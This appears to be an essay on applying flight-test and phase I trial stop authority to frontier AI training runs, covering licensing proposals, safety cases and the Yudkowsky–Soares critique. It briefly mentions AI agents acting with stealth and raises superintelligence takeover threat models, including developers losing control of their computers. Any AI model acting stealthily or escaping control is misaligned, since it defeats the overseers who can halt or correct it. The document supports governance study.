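# Flight-Test and Phase I Stop Authority Applied to Frontier AI Training

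## How test flights and phase I drug trials are stopped between steps

Stop authority is the recognised power to end the current step of a risky programme or forbid the next one. Flight testing and early drug trials have both relied on it for decades. A test crew flies a new aircraft a little faster, higher or harder each time, and doctors give a new drug to a few people at a low dose before anyone receives a higher one. Because nobody knows beforehand exactly where the danger begins, test crews and doctors take measurements at each step and use the evidence to decide whether to take the next. This is called a go/no-go decision.

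People disagree about whether the same power could govern the training of the most capable AI systems. A frontier training run is the computation that produces or further trains one of the most capable AI models of its time. Much of that computation goes into teaching a model to predict text. Another part is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and the training software adjusts it towards behaviour that scores well. During a run, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which they can test or resume training from. Effective compute measures the size of a run as the computation used multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A run with four times the computation of its predecessor, and algorithms that get twice as much out of each operation, has eight times the effective compute.

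Both sides of the dispute rely on how test flights and phase I trials are run, so it matters what counts as a step, what people measure, who decides, and what a halt does.

### Building up a test flight

An aircraft's envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which it can fly safely. Engineers first predict the envelope using calculations and wind tunnels. Pilots then find the actual limits by flying the aircraft in gradually more demanding conditions, a process called envelope expansion. The team starts from a condition it understands well and works outward through a list of test points. Each test point is one step in flight testing and consists of one manoeuvre at one stated condition, such as a turn at 350 knots and 20,000 feet.

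The Air Force Test Center (2022), which sets test-safety policy for the US Air Force's test wings, warns that a team may need smaller steps between test points where predictive analysis is missing or doubtful. It also wants teams to define in advance the criteria for continuing "or more importantly when to stop", which spares them from arguing about the criteria during a dive.

Before a test flight, the test team writes a safety plan that lists each hazard specific to the test, its possible causes, ways to make it less likely, and what the crew will do if it happens. The team rates each hazard by severity and probability. Loss of a life or an aircraft counts as catastrophic, as does damage of $2.5 million or more. The highest probability band starts at 10%. The Air Force Test Center acknowledges that these probabilities are hard to compute with confidence for new and unproven systems, so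 it also describes the bands in words. A test that goes beyond the aircraft's design limits belongs in the highest band, and one that only reaches those limits belongs in the band below.

An independent safety review board then reviews the plan and confirms or changes the rating. Its chair must not be under the control or influence of the organisation running the test, and must have direct access to the commander. The *412th Test Wing Test Safety Handbook* (Demsher, 2025), written for the wing that tests aircraft at Edwards Air Force Base in California, says that independent reviewers must not have substantially helped write the plan, and that their finances, professional standing and reputation must not depend on the result. For the same reason, it advises against taking reviewers from the aircraft's main contractor.

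However, the board can only recommend. An official called the test execution authority makes the decision and accepts the remaining risk. Riskier tests require a higher-ranking official. A squadron commander or equivalent decides on low-risk tests, and a wing commander decides on high-risk ones. According to Demsher, this official is in the chain of command of the organisation that carries out the test. For low-risk tests, the official is also the commander responsible for the mission's success.

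An external hold is a halt that an outside body orders and the organisation running the programme must obey. Military flight testing of this kind mostly does without one and relies on separating reviewers from testers inside the same service. Demsher describes an arrangement in which a contractor flies its own aircraft outside Air Force airspace with Air Force engineers helping in the control room. The Air Force official can refuse to let those engineers take part in a given test point. The contractor then carries the whole risk of that point, but the refusal by itself does not keep the aircraft on the ground. In civil aviation, the regulator is more directly involved in testing. *Aircraft Certification Service Flight Test Risk Management* (2021), an order of the US Federal Aviation Administration, sets risk-management requirements that anyone taking part in certification flight tests must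 follow.

### What happens in the control room

During the flight, sensors on the aircraft radio their readings to engineers in a control room on the ground. This telemetry lets the team decide whether to proceed to the next test point without landing the aircraft first. Under Edwards Air Force Base's *Test Control and Conduct* (2019), the crew flies from approved cards, each stating a test point's conditions, limits and go/no-go criteria. One person, the test conductor, talks to the pilot and makes the go/no-go call based on the engineers' analysis of the incoming data. Where the safety plan calls for a build-up, the control room clears each point separately.

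The conductor can end a test point. The test director, who supervises the control room, can end a test point or the whole mission, and the pilot can end either for any flight safety reason. Anyone else in the crew or the control room may recommend a stop to the conductor.

The calls are short, and the team agrees on their meaning before take-off. "Terminate" ends a manoeuvre that will not produce the result the team wants. "Abort" warns that the aircraft is about to exceed the planned limits, and the crew must start the planned recovery at once. "Knock-it-off" is for a dangerous situation that is still developing. Every crew involved stops manoeuvring, returns to safe flight and works out where the other aircraft are.

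Edwards Air Force Base also lists circumstances in which the team must end the test. One is when analysis of the data indicates that the aircraft may exceed a limit on the next test point, so the team may have to stop before anything has gone wrong. Another is when the team can no longer monitor any one of the readings that the safety plan treats as essential. This applies even if the aircraft is healthy, because the engineers no longer know that it is.

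Halting a test in flight loses little, partly because the crew can slow down, return to a condition that earlier flights have already shown to be safe, and land. The engineers then study the data, the team investigates anything unexpected, and any change to the plan goes back through safety review. The same aircraft usually flies again.

### A flutter calculation

In flutter testing, a measurement at one step can limit the next. Flutter is a self-reinforcing vibration in which the air bends a wing or tail, the bending changes the force of the air, and above a certain speed each swing is larger than the one before. The NASA report *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) describes it as an unstable oscillation that often ends in structural failure. Crews therefore cannot find the flutter speed by flying up to it. They need a precursor, a measurable sign that changes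 before a failure.

The usual precursor to flutter is a drop in damping, which measures how quickly a vibration dies away. If the crew jolts the structure below the flutter speed, the vibration fades. At zero damping it continues at the same strength, and below zero it grows. To measure damping, the crew shakes the aircraft with its control surfaces or with special devices, and computers on the ground estimate it from how the vibration fades. In the modern procedure Kehoe describes, engineers plot damping against speed and extend the trend to the next, faster test point. The test director uses this projection to decide whether the expansion continues.

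Take some invented numbers. An aircraft shows a damping of 0.060 at 300 knots, 0.045 at 350 and 0.030 at 400. (On the scale that engineers commonly use, a vibration with damping of 0.060 loses about 31% of its size with each swing, and one with 0.030 loses about 17%.) Damping has fallen by 0.015 for every 50 knots, or 0.0003 per knot. On a straight line, the speed at which it reaches zero is

400 + 0.030 / 0.0003 = 500 knots.

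The team now has a reason to avoid 500 knots, even though it has not flown near that speed. Tech Briefs, an engineering magazine, gives 15% as the traditional margin for error where damping trends suggest that flutter may be near. A 15% margin below 500 knots sets the limit at 425, so the team goes no faster than that instead of taking its usual 50-knot step to 450.

Now suppose the crew flies the 425-knot point. The straight line predicts a damping of 0.0225 there, and the instruments show 0.015. The aircraft is still stable, but damping has fallen twice as fast over the last 25 knots as it did before. If it keeps falling at the new rate, it will reach zero at 450 knots instead of 500, so the conductor has good grounds to say no. With 50-knot steps, the crew would have flown straight from 400 knots to 450.

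This example favors the method because the curve bends at a speed the aircraft survives. Kehoe gives three reasons why flutter testing was still hazardous in 1995, when computers and telemetry were long established. Crews have to fly close to the real flutter speed before the signs appear, damping measured at lower speeds does not accurately predict stability at higher ones, and an aircraft can go from stable to unstable within a few knots. *Flight flutter testing using pulse techniques*, an engineering paper on flutter tests with control-surface pulses and explosive charges, describes one case in which the trend predicted flutter and another in which the engineers could make no valid extrapolation.

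A test can also miss flutter if the crew doesn't shake the aircraft hard enough. Kehoe describes a 1950s test in which a crew used rudder movements to excite the tail and found no problem. Small rockets then set off flutter at a speed 5 knots lower. The rudder movements had been too gentle, and it would have been a mistake to expand the flight envelope based on that result.

Engineers have tried to improve on straight-line extrapolation. Tech Briefs calls damping trends "traditional, but unreliable" and reports on a tool, the flutterometer, that combines flight data with a mathematical model of the aircraft to predict where instability begins. Aircraft can sometimes fly safely beyond their flutter speed. Grauer, Reich and colleagues (2023) report that NASA did this with its X-56A research aircraft by using automatic control to suppress the vibration. Even so, a test team can work with an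 imperfect precursor, as long as it is good enough for the team to make the next step smaller when the evidence is bad, and the team has a rule that it will stop when it has no evidence.

### Dosing the first volunteers

A phase I trial is the first test of a drug in people, usually a few at a time at rising doses. US regulations put the usual total at 20 to 80 participants, who may be healthy volunteers or patients. The investigators study how the body processes the drug, how the drug affects the body, and which side effects appear as the dose goes up. Testing whether the drug works is mostly left to later trials.

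In a phase I trial, each step is a dose level. Investigators choose the first dose from animal studies and set it well below any dose they expect to cause harm. In many trials with healthy volunteers, they give the drug to one person first and wait, often for a day or more, before treating the rest of a small group. Regulators pressed for this precaution after six volunteers fell gravely ill in the TGN1412 trial of 2006. After the whole group has received the drug, the investigators review symptoms, blood tests, heart traces and the concentration of the drug in the blood before they give the next group a higher dose.

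The trial's protocol, or written plan, normally states who conducts the review and which findings rule out a higher dose. The reviewers are typically the investigators and doctors working for the sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial. People inside the programme therefore make the routine decision whether to go on to the next dose, much as they do in a flight-test control room. An ethics board and the government provide outside checks. In the United States, the ethics board, called an institutional review board, must approve the protocol before the trial begins and can withdraw its approval later.

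Cancer trials often use a simple rule, known as 3+3, to decide how to proceed after each dose. The participants are patients, and the investigators define beforehand which side effects are bad enough to count as dose-limiting toxicities.

- Treat three patients at the current dose. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, go up to the next dose.
- If one of the three has one, treat three more patients at the same dose. Go up only if none of the new three has one.
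- In every other case, stop going up. The dose is too high.

It is possible to work out exactly how often this rule lets a dose through. Let p be the true probability that a patient suffers a dose-limiting toxicity at the current dose, and suppose that patients respond independently of one another. The chance that all three of the first patients escape is (1 − p)³. The chance that exactly one of them does not is 3p(1 − p)², and in that case the next three must all escape, which has the probability (1 − p)³ again. Adding the two routes gives

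P(escalate) = (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³.

| True toxicity p | None of the first three | One of the first three, then none of the next three | Total chance of escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72.9% | 17.7% | about 91% |
| 0.3 | 34.3% | 15.1% | about 49% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 4.7% | about 17% |

The rule makes escalation less likely as toxicity rises, but it often errs. At a dose that seriously harms half of all patients, investigators following the rule still raise the dose about one time in six. At a dose that harms three in ten, they raise it about half the time. The rule can also stop a trial too early. If three successive doses each harm one patient in ten, about 26% of trials stop before getting past all three.

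The 3+3 rule almost never stops escalation for rare harm. If a dose is toxic to 1% of patients, the rule escalates about 99.9% of the time, because three or six patients are far too few to reveal harm that rare. People who use the rule accept this because it exposes very few patients at each dose level.

### The FDA's 30 days and the clinical hold

Before starting a phase I trial, a sponsor must send the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an investigational new drug application, or IND, with its protocols and the results of its animal studies. The rules are in part 312 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), published online as eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987). Under section 312.40, the application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, or earlier if the agency agrees, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. No investigator may give the drug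 to anyone until the application is in effect. Advarra's *How the IND 30-day Hold Impacts Clinical Trial Activities*, a guide from a commercial ethics-review firm, notes that this applies even if the ethics board has approved the trial.

A phase I trial can go ahead without the FDA's explicit approval if the agency does not respond within 30 days. The FDA reviews the plan for raising doses before the trial starts and can intervene afterwards, but it does not have to approve each dose.

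That power is the clinical hold, an order under section 312.42 that delays a proposed trial or suspends one already running. If the trial has not started, nobody may receive the drug. If it has, the sponsor may not put anyone new on the drug, and patients already taking it should stop unless the FDA specifically permits them to continue for their own safety. That exception matters because stopping a treatment suddenly can also be dangerous. The agency can also hold part of a trial and let the rest proceed, according to FDA guidance on responding to holds.

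The regulation gives five grounds for stopping a phase I trial. The plainest is that participants face, or would face, "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury". The FDA may also act if the investigators are not qualified, if the document that informs them about the drug is misleading or incomplete, or if a trial for a life-threatening disease improperly excludes men or women who could still have children. The fifth ground is that the application lacks the information needed to assess the risks, so the FDA can stop a trial without showing that the drug is dangerous. A test flight ends for the same reason when its telemetry fails, but in a drug trial a government agency makes the decision.

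Poor scientific design is not a ground for holding a phase I trial, although it is for later trials. When FDA wrote the hold into its regulations in 1987, several commenters welcomed the move, but a number objected to the proposed grounds and procedures, according to the agency's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*.

Under the rules in eCFR, the head of the FDA division that reviews the drug, or someone acting for that person, can issue the order by telephone, without a court or a long proceeding. The agency must first try to resolve the problem with the sponsor, unless patients face immediate and serious risk, and it must send a written explanation within 30 days of the order. A sponsor that disagrees can ask the agency to reconsider. In the worst cases, the FDA can terminate the application under section 312.44, which ends every trial under it. Normally the FDA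 has to propose termination and hear the sponsor's response first, but if the danger to health is immediate and substantial, the director of the relevant FDA centre must terminate the application at once and the hearing comes afterwards.

Getting out of a hold is harder than getting past the initial review. The sponsor has to correct the deficiency or otherwise satisfy the agency that the trial can proceed. Once the sponsor has submitted a complete response and asked in writing for the hold to end, the FDA has 30 days to answer. Congress set that deadline in the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act, according to an FDA rule. If the agency misses it, the trial stays stopped, whereas a new trial can begin if the agency doesn't respond. The default is more cautious for a held trial because someone has already found a specific reason for concern.

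### Five conditions for a halt that protects someone

Halting between steps seems to protect people in flight tests and phase I drug trials for the same reasons. Five conditions have to hold, and if a programme lacks one of them, even an elaborate stopping procedure may do little good.

1. Someone holds the power to halt, and the people who run the programme obey. A pilot who hears "abort" begins the recovery without debating it, and a sponsor that keeps dosing under a clinical hold breaks federal rules. A safety board that can only recommend does not meet this condition by itself. It needs an official behind it who will act on the recommendation.

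2. The programme has a step, meaning a place where it can wait safely while someone studies the results. An aircraft can slow down and land. A trial can leave the next group of volunteers untreated. If the dangerous change happened continuously, or if waiting were itself dangerous, there would be no obvious moment at which to say no.

3. There is a precursor. Falling damping warns of flutter, and milder reactions at a low dose may warn of severe ones at a higher dose. The sign has to appear before the harm, the team has to be measuring it, and it has to leave enough room for the halt to take effect. As the flutter and 3+3 examples show, a weak precursor can still be useful if the steps are small.

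4. The loss from a bad step is bounded, and somebody entitled to accept it has done so. This condition is easy to overlook, because step-by-step testing sounds like a way to avoid losses altogether. It isn't. Test aircraft crash, and volunteers fall ill. The method works because the worst likely outcome is usually the loss of an aircraft and its crew, or injury to a small group of people, and because the commander has accepted the first risk and the volunteers have given informed consent to the second. The survivors can then learn from the failure and change the next test.

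5. Rivals do not undo the halt. When the FDA holds one company's trial, a competitor may carry on with a similar drug and reach the market first. That hurts the company, and perhaps patients who are waiting for the drug. But the volunteers whom the hold protected are still safe, whatever the competitor does. The protection would be worth much less if a competitor's next step could injure those same volunteers.

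## The case for a stop between steps of AI training

Supporters of applying flight-test and Phase I practices to AI training disagree about how much to adopt. Their proposals range from AI developers taking up some of flight testers' habits to a government agency licensing each large training run and watching it closely enough to stop it partway.

### Flight-test habits for AI

The proposal in *The Right Stuff for AI* (O'Connor, 2023) is modest. Michael O'Connor, a US Space Force major and former flight test engineer at Edwards Air Force Base, would apply three flight-test practices to AI. AI standards should cover the human operator as well as the machine, just as the Pentagon's flying-qualities standard specifies how an aircraft must behave with a pilot at the controls. Testers should try systems on realistic tasks in the messy conditions where people will use them. They should also widen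 the range of test conditions step by step, starting where they trust the design and modelling most.

He writes about AI systems in general, with examples ranging from software that picks a recipe to military and medical systems that make life-or-death decisions. He uses "envelope" to mean limits on where people should use an AI and how it may behave. Built-in controls or human procedures can enforce these limits. He discusses training data as a source of human bias, but he doesn't propose halting a training run. His article supports that proposal only if we also assume that a half-trained model is like a prototype at an early test point, and that training it further is like flying the prototype faster.

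O'Connor acknowledges limits to the comparison. An AI can produce different outputs from the same input, and the envelope of a system that keeps learning may keep changing. He gives three possible reasons why AI is harder to analyse than even the most complex aircraft: it may be inherently harder, engineers may lack the right instruments, or the field may be too young. Only the first would be a lasting obstacle. He is encouraged by medicine, where long effort has produced real insight into the complicated human body. But a test team needs its instruments before it takes the next step, so the hope that somebody will eventually build them is a weak reason to take that step now.

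### A licence to train

*Certified Safe* (2024), by the Harvard undergraduate Cole Salvador, proposes an ambitious version in which a developer would need a regulator's explicit approval to train a frontier model and again to release it. Most of the design comes from type certification, the process by which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a new aircraft model. Salvador also borrows some features of drug approval, and people often call this kind of proposal an "FDA for AI".

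He wants approval before training because some of the danger arises before any sale. A trained model is in effect a single computer file, which a foreign government could steal or the company could use internally without the public knowing.

Salvador imagines a Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy. Development would have five phases, and the developer would need the agency's approval to move from one to the next. In the first phase, the developer would report how much computation it plans to use. Training runs above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would go through the process, but most smaller runs would be exempt. No known model had been trained with that much computation when he wrote.

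The developer then applies to a Board of independent machine-learning experts and agency officials for authorisation to train. The application has five parts:

- the model's design, its training data and its intended uses
- a timeline that states how much computation each stage of training will take
- predictions of the model's performance at successive checkpoints, each with a tolerance range
- safety measures strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the predicted one
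- evidence that the data centres are secure enough for a model that others will want to steal

The agency examines the predictions most closely. Developers can base them on scaling laws, which are formulas that relate performance to computation and are fitted to earlier models. If the agency can't verify the reasoning behind the predictions, it will probably refuse the application.

During training, inspectors check that the run matches what the Board authorised, and the developer tests the model at each checkpoint. If a result falls outside the tolerance range, the developer must revise its later predictions. If the revised predictions point to a much more capable model, the developer must also strengthen its safety and security measures. In extreme cases the Board can order a pause. Salvador gives the example of a model that already matches the best in the world a third of the way through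 training and will probably improve a lot more. The Board can also pause a run if it would probably have refused the application had it seen the revised predictions.

In an example with invented numbers, a developer predicts that its model will solve 30% of a set of hard software tasks a third of the way through training, 45% at two thirds and 55% at the end, each within 5 points. At the first checkpoint the model solves 42%, 7 points above the top of the predicted range. The developer revises its prediction for the end of the run to 75%. The Board had authorised safety measures suitable for a model that solves up to 65%, so the developer has to strengthen them. The Board then considers whether it would have authorised a run expected to reach 75%. If it would not have, it can order a pause with two thirds of the training still to come.

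Like a flutter test, the procedure compares a prediction with a measurement before the programme reaches the dangerous region. But in a flutter test with build-up, the control room clears every point. In *Certified Safe*, training continues past a checkpoint unless the Board steps in, and the usual response to a surprise is more protection rather than a halt. This is closer to the FDA's oversight of a phase I trial, though Salvador is stricter than the FDA about the start, because a training run would need his agency's explicit approval to begin.

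The scheme gives developers a reason to predict their models' capabilities accurately. A developer that overestimates them has to pay for protection it doesn't need, and one that underestimates them risks a pause. Salvador acknowledges, though, that the forecasting methods may miss capabilities that emerge suddenly.

While the run continues, the agency and the developer draw up requirements for release and plan experiments to test each one. After training, the developer carries out the experiments, the agency repeats some of them with full access to the model, and the Board decides whether to allow release and under what conditions. The agency can later suspend or revoke its approval.

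As evidence that this sort of regulation works, Salvador points out that US commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and the time he wrote, with more than ten million flights a year. But the figure covers flights by aircraft that had already passed certification, not test flights, so it supports the gate before release much better than it supports a pause during training.

Salvador rates twelve obstacles to his own scheme and considers five of them "deep", meaning that approval regulation will not succeed without a lot more work:

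- Companies might secretly use a model that the agency has not approved.
- The agency might not be able to write a complete list of requirements for a safe release.
- Developers might not be able to show that a model meets them.
- The computation threshold might stop picking out the dangerous models.
- The process might slow American companies too much.

He is much less worried about secret training, because few data centres can handle a frontier run and the spending is hard to hide. Secret use inside a company is harder to detect, and a developer could show regulators one model and deploy another. If he is right, an agency could enforce a halt more easily during training than afterwards, which is an argument for intervening early.

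The threshold problem is easy to put in numbers. Research that *Certified Safe* cites found that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months, while hardware gives twice as much computation per dollar about every two years. Four years contain six of the first kind of halving and two of the second. A model that cost $150 million to train in 2024 would therefore cost about

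$150 million / (2⁶ × 2²) ≈ $0.6 million

in 2028, close to the $1 million in a forecast Salvador quotes. If the threshold stays put, more and more dangerous models fall below it. If the agency lowers the threshold to catch them, it has to license a crowd of small developers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that recent events have undermined the assumption behind most such rules, that larger runs of text-prediction training are the main source of new capabilities. Salvador's threshold counts all training computation, including reinforcement learning, so that objection weakens his proposal less than it weakens a rule about text prediction alone.

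### Where approval regulation fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) are more sceptical in *An FDA for AI?*. Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA's power, and Carson Ezell ask whether that kind of power suits frontier AI. They define approval regulation as regulation of a product that combines "experimental minima", a minimum amount of testing the company must do, with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results.

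In a passage that *Certified Safe* quotes, they argue that a regulator probably sets a higher bar for launching a product than the company would, which gives the company a reason to test more. They also argue that a drug company has a strong incentive to behave well in front of the regulator, because its future profits depend on getting more drugs approved. Salvador thinks the same holds for AI companies, because their best models fall behind within a year or so.

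Carpenter and Ezell nevertheless think approval regulation would suit frontier AI badly if governments applied it simplistically. They name four areas where the fit is weak.

An AI model is hard to define as a regulated product. A drug is a particular molecule at a particular dose, but developers keep adjusting a model, and users can get more out of it with better prompts or additional software. Whoever orders a halt therefore has to specify which work must stop, because an order that covers only the main training run might leave the developer free to improve an existing checkpoint in other ways.

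The uncertainty about harm from AI is what economists call Knightian, meaning that nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes, or perhaps even list them. The FDA can draw on long experience with drugs and on large trials, but Carpenter and Ezell regard AI as a poor match for that world of "large samples and well-defined risks". They also warn that regulators may assume future harms will be no worse than past ones.

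Harm from an AI system may reach people who have never used it, for example if the system helps someone spread a computer virus. A toxic drug, by contrast, injures the people who take it, and they do not pass the injury on.

One company may train an AI model, another may adapt it, and a third may build it into a product. A clinical hold works on a sponsor because the sponsor is responsible for the whole trial, but the organisation that trains a model may not control what happens to it next.

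Despite these problems, Carpenter and Ezell think the idea remains plausible if regulators experiment with and revise their rules, learn from other forms of AI regulation, and have better ways of evaluating and testing models. Even then, they expect to overcome only some of the difficulties. Their position is therefore compatible with starting a limited scheme now, but it offers little support for copying the FDA's rules almost unchanged.

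### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

Other supporters start from the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Britain's nuclear industry introduced the method in 1965, and industries such as aviation and railways have since adopted it. The developer writes the argument, and reviewers look for flaws in it.

A safety case requires the developer to show that the next training step is safe, so the run stops by default when there is too little evidence to tell. If reviewers instead had to prove danger before halting a run, it would continue under the same uncertainty. The FDA's power to hold a phase I trial for lack of information rests on the same reasoning.

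*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a gradual route to such a rule. At first, companies would only have to notify the government before a frontier training run. Later, they would have to submit an argument that the run is acceptably safe, with evidence about expected capabilities, information security and testing plans. Eventually, a regulator might have to approve particular runs, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. A run would go ahead only if the regulator was assured that the risk was low enough. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also describes approval regulation as requiring a safety case before development starts.

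Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree. The top is a claim such as "this training run will not cause a catastrophe". The branches are narrower claims about each way a catastrophe could happen, and the leaves are test results and other evidence. A reviewer can follow the branches to find any claim that doesn't hold.

Some researchers have suggested attaching a probability to each claim and combining them. If a case rests on 10 independent claims that must all be true, and reviewers are 99.7% sure of each, their confidence in the whole case is 0.997¹⁰, or about 97%. With 100 such claims, it is 0.997¹⁰⁰, or about 74%. For comparison, the FAA will not license a commercial rocket launch unless the expected number of casualties is at most 0.0001. AI developers currently have no reliable way to get near that precision, so a safety case for a training run would depend heavily on judgment.

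The arguments at the top of the tree are also changing. Developers have often relied on inability arguments, which hold that a model is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) concludes that they will probably stop working for the most capable systems, and mentions the stealth that OpenAI's agents showed in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer could instead argue that its model is safe in any setting because it is aligned, meaning it reliably does what people intend. Its authors know of no such argument that a developer could give its customers. That leaves control arguments, which rest on the safeguards around a model. They suit a training run better than a released product, since the developer runs the safeguards itself during training. If a developer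 could not make even a control argument, a burden-of-proof rule would stop the run.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, support the use of safety cases for AI but think that AI researchers use the term without following much of the established method. In established practice, engineers begin the safety case when development begins and revise it until they retire the system. Frontier AI researchers mostly use safety cases to try to justify releasing a model that already exists. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development. Tests confirm those decisions, but nobody would accept an engine merely because it had not failed a test.

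This criticism matters for anyone who wants to halt training. One of the founding papers on AI safety cases, by Clymer and colleagues, focuses on release decisions and only notes that its framework could also apply to decisions about whether to continue training. Supporters of a halt during training can borrow the general method from this literature, but they will find few worked examples of the argument they need. The older practice that Feakins and colleagues recommend would help, because it involves considering hazards before training, for instance by removing information about biological weapons from the data.

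The same critique also complicates stopping between steps. Feakins and colleagues object to a separate "pretraining safety case", arguing that the stages of development affect one another and that reviewers should assess them together. But a go/no-go decision has to be about one step. A developer could reconcile the two by keeping a single safety case for the whole project and updating it at every checkpoint, so that reviewers judge the next step in light of everything before it.

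They also find that some AI safety cases attach test results to a claim without an argument that connects them, and that one proposal would turn safety cases into fixed standards, although the method's main advantage is that it can adapt to each system. They warn of "paper safety", the bureaucratic habit of producing a document that confirms what the organisation has already decided to do.

### The argument as premises and a conclusion

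Safety-critical industries have used safety cases. Feakins and colleagues set out the reasoning for AI developers to use them too, which rests on the premise that techniques from those industries can work for frontier AI. They add that the argument holds only if somebody actually carries the relevant techniques over. If AI developers adopt only the name, the success of the older industries is no reason to expect success in AI.

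The wider argument for stop authority over training has the same structure. Each of the five conditions for a protective halt supports one of the argument's premises, the second through the sixth.

1. In flight tests and phase I trials, the power to halt between steps protects people when the five conditions hold.
2. Someone can order a developer to halt a frontier training run, and the developer will obey. *(Condition 1: authority.)* Salvador's Board would have this power by law.
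3. A training run has points where it can wait safely while people study the model. *(Condition 2: a step.)* Supporters point to checkpoints, since a developer can save the model, test it and resume training later.
4. Tests at one of these points can warn of danger before further training causes harm, and early enough for a halt to work. *(Condition 3: a precursor.)* Salvador relies on comparing predicted capabilities with measured ones.
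5. The loss from a bad step is bounded, and someone entitled to accept the risk has accepted it. *(Condition 4: a bounded and accepted loss.)* A public regulator could perhaps accept a limited risk for the public.
6. Rivals that continue training do not undo the protection. *(Condition 5: rivals.)* A licensing law would at least bind every developer in the country.
7. No other difference between AI training and the two older activities removes the protection.

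Therefore, the power to halt between steps of a frontier training run would protect people.

In this form, the argument does not require a model to resemble an aircraft or a drug in general. A difference between them counts against the argument only if it makes one of the premises false. Most differences between software and aircraft do not affect whether someone can safely wait.

The premises are not equally well supported. The published proposals cover authority and steps in much more detail than bounded loss, and Feakins and colleagues show why bounded loss is a difficult premise. Safety engineers measure a risk by combining the probability of harm with its severity. If a system might cause human extinction, the severity seems infinite, so even a tiny probability makes the risk unacceptable. Feakins and colleagues respond with a principle from British safety law, that risk should be "as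 low as reasonably practicable". Whoever is responsible must keep reducing the risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Regulators normally combine this principle with an upper limit on risk that no activity may exceed, but nobody has yet agreed on a limit for AI.

Putting the burden of proof on the developer makes the precursor premise easier to satisfy. Reviewers would need to recognise when the developer's evidence of safety is too weak, just as control room staff have to notice when they have lost telemetry, but they would no longer need a test that reliably detects danger. They would also halt some runs that were safe. So even if a halt would protect people, the case for giving governments the power to order one also depends on the premise that the protection is worth those delays.

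## Two opposed cases against the transfer

Two groups reject this argument for opposite reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want the world to stop developing frontier AI, think a halt between training steps is too weak because the accident they fear would leave nobody to learn from it. Other critics, who see AI as a technology much like earlier ones, think a compulsory halt would lead to deaths, protect big companies, or target a stage of development where little harm arises.

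### An accident that allows no second attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far surpasses people at everything, including science and war. Their *Resources for Chapter 10*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines ASI alignment as the challenge of getting useful work from such a system reliably and without a catastrophe. Their case against relying on stepwise testing has five premises:

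1. AI progress will not stop at human level. *The Problem*, an essay that takes the same position, points out that programs for board games and protein-structure prediction spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before far surpassing them.
2. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could kill everyone, so nobody would get to try again.
3. Any experiment that people are sure to survive is an experiment on a system too weak to do this.
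4. A method for keeping a superintelligence safe therefore has to work the first time, in conditions that nobody has tested.
5. Engineers often fail at new projects that allow only one attempt, and AI researchers understand their systems much less well than those engineers understood theirs.

The third premise is close to true by definition, so most of the dispute is about the others. In *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) supports the fifth with the example of Mars Observer, an $813 million NASA probe. NASA lost contact three days before the probe was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up during the 11-month flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA's engineers knew the relevant physics and had earlier probes to learn from, but no test on Earth reproduced 11 months in zero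 gravity.

He also answers the objection that AI will improve gradually, giving people time to react. France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts, to stop a sudden German attack. It defended the Ardennes forest more lightly because its generals thought a German army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through. The Germans came through fast enough to win in 1940. The invasion was gradual in that battalions crossed the border one after another, but France couldn't rebuild its defences between them. Under stop authority, a step therefore helps only if the pause is long enough to fix what the last step revealed.

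One reader replied that Germany also had a single attempt at invading France and succeeded. Having only one attempt makes a failure permanent but doesn't by itself make failure likely. Yudkowsky needs the rest of the fifth premise to show that failure is likely.

Another of his examples is about recovery. NASA built the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio, so that engineers could fix problems after it reached Mars. In November 1982, an update meant to protect its ageing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact. Similarly, an AI developer can stop a run and return to an earlier checkpoint only as long as the developer still controls the computers.

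### Failures that people survive but don't understand

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI companies learn enough from the failures they do survive. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), from the same supplement, they compare AI companies with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts during a launch simulation in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component. They traced the fire's probable cause to a worn wire near a leaking coolant line, and found that the pure oxygen in the cabin had made the fire worse. Of the next 16 missions, 15 worked. By contrast, when an AI model misbehaves, its developer typically retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside the model.

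They also expect the early signs to be unimpressive. A low dose of a drug often causes a milder form of the harm from a high dose, but they argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. It may do something odd in a laboratory test, which people can dismiss as role-play.

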